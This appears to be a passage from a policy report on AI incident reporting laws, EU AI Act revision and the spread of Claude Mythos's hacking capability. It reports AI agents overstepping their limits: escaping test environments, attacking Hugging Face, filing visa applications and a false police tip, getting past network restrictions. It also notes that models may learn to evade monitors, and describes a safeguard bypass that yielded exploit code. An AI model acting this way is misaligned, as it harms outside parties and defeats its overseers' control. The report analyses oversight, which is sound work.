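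OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would have applied to OpenAI's own most embarrassing incident of the year.

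European law has a broader but vague trigger for reporting. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI and Anthropic told the EU about their July incidents before making them public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. OpenAI also filed an incident report about the German wiki. It did not file one about another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Informal contact may warn officials just as quickly, but formal reports must by law be accurate and are easier to compare.

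The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to covering near misses. Reportable incidents would include a model's attempts to evade control, gain unauthorised access or resist being shut down, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов'язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), so an attempt could count even if it failed. However, much would depend on the Commerce Department, which would choose the models and set the thresholds in consultation with developers, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers have knowledge the department needs, but they would be helping to decide which of their own failures they have to report.

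A later bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, appears to define incidents too narrowly to cover the Hugging Face attack. Two congressmen introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. The bill would give companies 15 days to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that an incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and that the bill covers only systems offered to other people, whereas the Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model.

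Exempting tests from reporting makes sense because developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in them. A law that made developers report every instance would overwhelm the regulator with reports and might discourage thorough testing. The exemption should end when an agent affects anything outside the test.

### The October guidance and the White House demand

In October, Anthropic told the White House about the visa applications and the police tip. On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. It called this process "not optional", but PJ Media notes that the statement included no penalty for staying silent. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force agreed to develop ways for AI companies to warn the government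 of breaches and other problems, but did not discuss new laws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

The next day the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the agencies' two main definitions. A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight their operator imposed. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

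An ordinary cybersecurity incident is an attack on a computer system or its data. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. An unauthorised payment or message can count. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so those actions don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, because the model was instructed to work in a practice environment and left it.

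The police tip is less clear. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, according to AP's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and the company said the model seemed to be producing sample content. The model may therefore have roughly followed its instructions, and the mistake may have been to have it do so on live websites. This makes little difference to the police. A reporting duty would be easier to apply if it depended on the effect, so that a developer had to report whenever an agent it was training or testing entered or altered an outside system without the owner's permission. Trivial cases could go into a monthly summary.

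Under these practices, developers should expect agents to find weaknesses in their controls frequently, and should keep the monitoring logs where the agents can't alter them. After an incident, they should shut down the agents involved, pause similar ones, and preserve the model and its records. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. They should also retrain the model carefully, because punishing only the misbehaviour a monitor detects could teach the model to avoid detection while continuing to misbehave.

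Developers should also tell anyone whose systems were compromised, make any reports the law requires, and then share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. CISA said the guidance was particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. According to the TechRadar piece, the guidance doesn't tell organisations like Hugging Face, which weren't training or testing these agents, how to protect themselves. The piece's author works for a company that sells security services, but the criticism is fair, since outsiders discovered several of these incidents.

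The guidance may still gain some legal force. National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for whether an AI company behaved reasonably. A court could then hold a company responsible for damage partly because it had ignored the recommended practices, even though no law required them.

### Compulsory or voluntary reports

Voluntary disclosure has produced more information than the law required. Companies described dozens of incidents in 2026, many of them minor. A legal duty to report can encourage companies to disclose only what fits the law's definition of an incident. Early rules may also define the wrong things, as the AI Kill Switch Act does.

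But voluntary disclosure penalises companies that look for incidents. Anthropic searched its records thoroughly and got headlines about hacking and murder tips, while a competitor that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. Disclosures were also late, and some came only after independent researchers had found the activity, as CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes. Requiring companies to search their logs at fixed intervals, and to finish each search by a deadline, would make it harder for them to benefit from not looking. It would also shorten the 72 days before discovery, which a reporting deadline counted from discovery does not affect.

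In aviation, airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents immediately, while most near-miss reporting is voluntary and protected. The same division would suit AI. Reports would be compulsory when an agent reached an outside system or escaped its operator's control, and voluntary for failed attempts and weaknesses that an engineer noticed in time.

Aviation's immunity for people who report mistakes mainly protects individuals. A pilot can report a mistake without asking the airline, and hundreds of thousands of people are in a position to do so. Only a few companies run frontier AI agents, and if their lawyers approve every report, promising the company immunity may not make its engineers much more candid. Engineers therefore need their own channel, and the EU has one. It lets employees and contractors of AI developers report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according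 to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). However, it is for reporting violations of the law, and near misses often don't break the law.

### Candour and lawsuits

A useful incident report records what failed, who knew about it and when. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to know the same things. The October guidance doesn't address legal privilege, which can keep a company's communications with its lawyers out of court. National Law Review therefore advises companies to consider having lawyers direct their investigations. This is sensible advice for each company, but everyone else will learn less from the incidents.

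Complete immunity would be a mistake. Lawsuits brought out the tobacco companies' internal files when nothing else had, and an organisation that an agent has damaged should be able to claim compensation. American law on air accidents offers a compromise. Nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in a civil suit for damages, but the underlying facts remain available to both sides. An AI law could protect a company's analysis of its own mistakes and reduce penalties for inadvertent failures that it reports promptly, while still giving courts access to the logs. A company that concealed an incident or repeated one through carelessness would lose these protections.

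The victims may want secrecy too. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* explains that Anthropic left the outside organisations unnamed in its October report because some of them had asked it to. The task force met again on 12 November and discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. Removing names before publication, as NASA does, would address much of this concern while still letting others learn from the incidents.

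### Who should investigate

Regulators need incident reports to enforce the rules, but fear of punishment makes people less forthcoming, as the FAA found in 1975. The EU's AI Office has this problem because it receives the reports and can also seek fines. But it can require answers, and it issued its first binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

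METR has come closest to being an independent investigator. It examined the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic has promised to work with it on an independent review of the Claude breaches. But METR can investigate only if a company gives it access, and a company that dislikes its findings might refuse access the next time.

The NTSB can investigate without an invitation and can demand evidence. It is separate from the FAA and imposes no penalties. It can't make the FAA follow its recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must respond to them within 90 days and explain in writing why it has rejected any.

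An AI version of the NTSB would have to work faster, because air accident investigations often take more than a year, and developers would have replaced the model involved by then. But the NTSB normally publishes preliminary facts within about a month. An AI board could do the same, and could warn other developers privately before that. It would need engineers who could read an agent's logs, and they are scarce and well paid. Borrowing staff from AI companies would be cheaper, but would give investigators a reason to be lenient with companies they might work for later.

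In November a cross-party group in the House of Representatives launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of incidents itself. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rapid-response body that will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence. The caucus might tell Congress quickly what happened in an incident, but politicians with industry contacts cannot replace investigators with legal powers.

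### What had changed by December

Some engineering practices changed within weeks. Anthropic ended the automated test that produced the police tip, limited some kinds of internet access during testing, and began altering its training to make models less likely to work around restrictions. It would have been harder to persuade a company to make these changes if the risk had been hypothetical.

NIST intends to revise its main incident-response guidance for AI, and may add a part on misuse and malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The agency will also set up a group to share lessons. In November, the White House task force reported "progress" on national standards for reporting safety incidents.

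But by 1 December Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to report control incidents. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill, to expand incident reporting, and that Democrats planned, once they took control of Congress in January, to investigate how AI companies disclose incidents. Serious proposals existed before the summer, so the incidents mostly added urgency and showed where the drafts were too narrow.

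On 20 September, ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got past the network restrictions on a training run. OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the incident within days, so detection and reporting had improved. But containment had failed again, even though the company had strong reasons to get it right. This suggests that a reporting law should also let someone outside the company check the repairs before the agents restart.

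## The EU AI Act: writing rules that can be revised as AI changes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The Act's drafters faced a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge had described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course fairly easily but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes this as a tension between knowledge and control that is more severe for some technologies than for others.

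A gradual takeoff should ease Collingridge's dilemma somewhat, because legislators can write a modest rule early and correct it several times, although governments rarely revise old rules.

### What counts as adaptive regulation

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, set two conditions for what this account calls adaptive regulation. A government must commit in advance to re-examining a rule from scratch, and it must organise the collection of new evidence for that review. They checked 32 American initiatives that were supposed to revisit existing rules, and only five met both conditions. Six others promised regular reviews, but the researchers couldn't confirm that any had taken place. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence. The highway safety agency carefully studied the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed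 as a result.

The most developed example is the American limit on airborne particles. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years. The particle standard originally covered all suspended dust and soot. Studies then found that smaller particles were more closely linked to illness, so the EPA changed what it measured as well as how much it allowed. In 1987 it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and in 1997 it added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews.

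The EPA often missed its five-year deadlines and started several reviews only after losing lawsuits. McCray and colleagues found that agencies seldom want this kind of system and outsiders such as Congress had usually imposed it. In all five cases, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule.

Companies often dislike revisable rules too. Morgan (2014) describes a proposal to revise American rules on storing carbon dioxide underground every eight years. An industry group objected that it needed certainty, but accepted the idea after learning that revisions wouldn't affect existing licences except where there was a major risk. The same compromise would weaken revised AI rules only slightly for most models, which developers replace within a year or two. It would weaken them more for open-weight models, because copies can stay in use indefinitely.

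### From uses to models

The 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit assessment and policing. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can serve thousands of uses.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, this omission was hard to defend. The European Parliament and the member states added rules for general-purpose models during negotiations, although France, Germany and Italy still opposed binding duties in November 2023. Negotiators agreed on a text that December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers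 as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

All these developers must document their models and have a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

### The adjustable parts

The Act's drafters left several parts open to change without a new law.

| Part of the Act | How it changes |
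|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold for systemic risk | The Commission amends it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Parliament or the member states have three months to block the change, or six if they ask for more time |
| Classification of a particular model | The Commission can designate a model itself or after an alert from the scientific panel |
| Code of Practice | The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, organises revisions with developers and outside experts |
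| List of high-risk uses | The Commission reviews it every year and can amend it by delegated act |
| The Act as a whole | The 2024 text requires a full evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that, but any amendment needs new legislation |

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Developers must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching that threshold, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but can argue that their model is an exception. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art.

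It is hard to say whether the compute threshold should go up or down, because that depends on which models it is meant to cover. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank CFG, cites Epoch AI estimates that each year training compute grows four- to fivefold and algorithms become about three times as efficient. After two years, a developer could match a 10^25-operation model with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, so the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about a ninth of its current level to keep covering the same capability. Over the same two years, training compute would have grown 16- to 25-fold, so covering only the very largest models would mean raising the threshold by about that much.

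The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the aim of the training-compute threshold as singling out the most advanced models, which favours raising it as models improve. That would spare smaller developers some paperwork. But a model that could help someone attack a power grid remains dangerous when better models appear. Training compute is also a poor measure of the gains from letting a model reason longer when answering, as Xavier (2026) notes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. The Commission can designate smaller models individually, using criteria such as their number of users and access to tools, so it could raise the general threshold and still cover dangerous models below it, provided it can identify them.

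The scientific panel of 60 experts could help with that. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU or qualifies for the systemic-risk label. As at the EPA, scientists assess the evidence and officials decide what to do. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but requiring it to publish its reasons for rejecting one would make alerts harder to ignore.

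The Code of Practice is the most flexible part. Independent experts wrote it in consultation with companies and others, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the law. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign. Signatories with systemic-risk models write their own safety frameworks and reassess them at least once a year. Companies still decide much of the detail, as they do with their voluntary thresholds, but a developer that weakens its framework too far now risks a fine. The Act required the code by 2 May 2025, but it came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

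Revising the rules may still not reduce harm. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies redesign their products around whatever categories a regulator chooses, so harm moves elsewhere while compliance appears to improve. Paz doesn't measure how often this happens with AI, but a developer could stop training just below a compute threshold. Frequent revision would at least give the Commission a chance to respond.

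### Enforcement up to December 2026

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates those requests to 24 August, five days earlier than Mondaq does. In one set, the AI Office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

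On 11 September, after news of more agent incidents, a spokesman for the Commission said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The scientific panel met on 9 October to discuss the incidents. On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

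Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked complete information. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations could follow. By early December the Commission had announced no fine or recall under these powers.

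Four months is too short to conclude that enforcement is weak, because the Commission needs time to prepare cases that can withstand a court challenge. Staffing is a bigger worry. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, who would have to examine models from many developers. Most of those developers can pay engineers far more than the Commission can.

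The incidents also exposed a gap that the adjustable parts can't fill. The 2024 text mostly applies once a developer puts a model on the market and exempts earlier testing, so some lawyers think it didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official answered that the rules don't cover testing itself but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

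This reading makes sense, but a court may reject it. The drafters expected the computing power threshold and the list of risky uses to change, so they made both easy to revise. They did not anticipate that models could cause serious trouble before release, and only new legislation can clearly settle how the Act applies in that case.

### The Omnibus: adaptation or retreat?

The EU passed new legislation in 2026, mainly to give companies more time to comply with the AI Act. The Commission proposed this law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI were due to start. It delayed the duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

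The case for the delay is mostly practical. According to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, technical standards for complying with the rules weren't ready, and some countries were late in naming the authorities that would enforce them. Companies would have had to guess what the law required. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, points out that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The timetable for the rules on general-purpose models didn't change. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the AI Office gained powers over certain AI systems, including inspections and penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. The amendments also ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

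Critics can reply that the EU set the deadlines and then failed to prepare for them. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives publicly asked for a two-year pause, and they got much of it. People whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job or loan must wait another 16 months for the Act's main protections. Some duties may also shrink. By August 2027 the Commission must decide where existing product-safety laws protect people well enough to limit the Act's requirements, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

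The delay meets neither of McCray and colleagues' conditions for adaptive regulation. It didn't come from a scheduled review, and because the high-risk duties had never applied, nobody had evidence of how well they worked. The EU had learned only that its own preparations were behind schedule. That was a reasonable ground for some delay, but it had no bearing on how dangerous these uses of AI were. The Omnibus was therefore a partly forced retreat on high-risk uses, but not a retreat on frontier models, since the duties for those models went ahead and the Omnibus strengthened the AI Office.

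The Commission had wanted the duties to start when standards were ready, or on the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which should make another delay less likely. Companies help to write the standards, so a start date that depended on finishing them would have given some companies a reason to work slowly. But companies have now seen a fixed date move once, and they will probably ask for another delay in 2027.

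### Is this too slow?

A rough way to judge the Act's speed is to compare its timetable with OpenAI's numbered generations of models.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal | OpenAI's latest generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 | GPT-3 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 | GPT-4 |
| General-purpose duties apply | August 2025 | 51 | GPT-4, with GPT-5 five days later |
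| Commission can enforce them | August 2026 | 63 | GPT-5, with GPT-6 a month later |
| Most high-risk duties apply | December 2027 | 79 | – |
| Duties for AI in products apply | August 2028 | 87 | – |

Two new model generations came out between the proposal and the first day of enforcement, and a third followed a month later. Version numbers are partly marketing, and this count leaves out OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024, which was arguably a bigger change than some numbered releases. The gap looks worse when measured by capability, because if AI time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow 16-fold during the 16-month delay alone.

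CFG concludes that rules which take years can't govern technology that changes in months, and warns that the Act will be difficult to amend. The first point is largely right about the high-risk rules. But the Omnibus became law about eight months after it was proposed, compared with 39 months for the original Act, so the EU can amend the Act fairly quickly when governments and industry agree. An amendment that developers opposed would probably take longer.

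The rules for general-purpose models have also held up better than the timetable suggests. They require developers to assess and reduce serious risks but don't specify the technology, so they could cover AI agents, which barely existed when negotiators agreed on the rules. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, Constantin (2026) notes that much of what Amodei asked for in September was already law in Europe. For example, Virkkunen says that developers of very capable models must use outside experts to test them. In this case, legislators acted a year before the industry's leaders publicly asked for something similar.

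The Act's timetable would be useless in a takeoff lasting months, but over five or ten years it is workable, though slow, if the law states broad duties and leaves the details to people who can change them quickly. The full evaluation due in 2029 is much too late to be the main chance to correct the Act. Xavier proposes reviews every three or six months for public bodies that use AI, with extra reviews of incidents and near misses. He hasn't tested this, and legislators couldn't work at that pace, but the AI Office and the scientific panel might be able to.

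### Audits, and capacity before restrictions

American states have tried giving auditors more of the work. California's SB 813 relies on a registry of AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection against lawsuits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

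Auditors can update their tests without waiting for a legislature, and they can pay higher salaries than a government office. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. A registry can exclude incompetent auditors, but it doesn't remove this conflict unless the state also assigns the auditors or checks a sample of their work. Annual audits are far more frequent than the EU's four-year evaluations, but a developer might still release several models between audits.

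In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI but mostly hold off on restrictions. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government capacity to test models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect the burden on AI companies to be negligible and the main cost to fall on taxpayers. They reason that nobody yet knows which restrictions will make sense, but almost any future policy will need informed officials, who take years to recruit and train.

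Their approach avoids the EU's mistake of setting detailed duties before anyone was ready to apply them. It would also have given the AI Office more than 36 people to evaluate models. Their estimate of the burden is probably too low, since compulsory testing before release could delay a valuable product by weeks.

Once a government has built up expertise, it faces the greater difficulty of getting the power to restrict AI. Collingridge's dilemma applies to restrictions as much as to expertise. If the government waits until the danger is clear, it will have to ask for new powers from a legislature that the industry has had years to lobby, in an economy that by then depends on AI. If the law takes another 39 months, well-trained officials will spend that time monitoring AI without the power to restrict it, much as the American highway agency studied its rules without changing them.

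Legislators could reduce this risk by passing the restrictions now but having them take effect only when a defined trigger is met. For example, the law could require government approval for training runs once independent evaluators found that a model could carry out a major cyberattack without human help. Companies would know the conditions in advance, which would address part of their complaint about uncertainty. Legislators would also need to set a date for reviewing the trigger, because a test written in 2026 may not suit the models of 2029.

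## Claude Mythos and the months before a dangerous capability spreads

Laws like the EU's take years to change, but a dangerous AI capability can spread from one company to the general public in months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the best-documented case so far. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic withheld it from general release. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

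### How a capability spreads

A new capability usually appears first in one of the most expensive models, and then training such a model gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, describes two effects of this. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so developers with smaller budgets can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year. The biggest spender therefore tends to discover a dangerous capability first, and has a stronger model by the time others reach that capability.

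Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.2 million after four years. But it would still cost about $58 million after six months, so cheaper training alone can't give a small group a frontier capability that quickly.

Other routes are faster. A well-funded competitor can train a comparable model and publish its weights, and then anyone can have the capability by paying only to run the model. Someone who steals the weights also avoids paying for training. A developer can also train its own model on a better model's outputs, which is called distillation.

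Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and by delaying their spread for a limited time.

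She opposes trying to stop the spread permanently. If a bomb needed less uranium every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability would become invasive and ineffective in the same way. She concedes that a buffer may be too short if several new threats arrive within a few years. She is also much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

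### What the AI Security Institute measured

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, each of which tests a specific hacking skill. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

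In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but no model had solved the second range before. A model's abilities can evidently grow without a new product launch, so a buffer may begin before outsiders know about it.

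In November 2025 AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. AISI couldn't measure the margin precisely because Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt.

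The simulated networks were small and weakly defended. Nobody was looking for intruders, setting off an alarm had no consequences, and the attacker started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack poorly protected organisations by itself, but couldn't say how it would do against good defences. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic's lead over other closed models lasted weeks at most.

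### Who got access, and what they repaired

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to Claude Mythos to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic favoured organisations whose software many others depend on, because one repair to that software can protect millions of people.

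By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version. Repairs were much slower in the more than 1,000 open-source projects that Anthropic also scanned, many of which depend on volunteer maintainers.

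| Serious open-source flaws, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some of them unchecked | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

If the unchecked flaws were like the checked ones, there were nearly 3,900 serious flaws in all, and maintainers had repaired about 2 per cent of them.

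This was an early count. Software makers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, and many of those periods had only just started. Anthropic also thought it had missed some repairs. But some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, though that presumably excludes flaws not yet repaired, which may be harder to fix.

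Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool used a less capable public model to repair more than 2,100 flaws, though Anthropic doesn't say how many were serious.

On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare, which were mostly missing from the first group. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools. In October it opened a programme that let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its newer models, including Mythos 5.1.

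More discoveries also left more flaws unrepaired. E&E News' *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* reports that in August the acting US federal chief information security officer said the repair backlog was larger than ever.

### The June order

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strict safeguards against cyber misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

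Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If that is right, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever the order denied them.

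On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, over 100 of them according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and it had promised federal agencies more early access to test new models and their safeguards. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless requests, and CyberScoop expects this to make Fable less useful for defence. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

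A government may need to stop a release before it can publish its evidence. Anthropic agrees that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. The June order lacked even an agreed measure of how serious the bypass was.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since proposed a system for scoring bypasses of AI safeguards. It rates each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and turn into an attack. The Amazon technique would apparently score low on how much it adds to existing tools. But governments should write the final version, because these companies would be grading failures in their own products.

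### How long was the buffer?

In July AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison of open-weight and closed models. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on individual tasks and Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on the ranges. AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's estimate for the newer GLM-5.3.

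| Source of estimate | Lag | When similar models would follow Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most of 2025 | 6–10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Barry, for GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | October to November 2026 |
| Anthropic's forecast in June for rival companies, open-weight or not | 6–12 months from June | December 2026 to June 2027 |

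AISI warned that its figures didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. An early test in July gave mixed results, when AISI and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so on 20.

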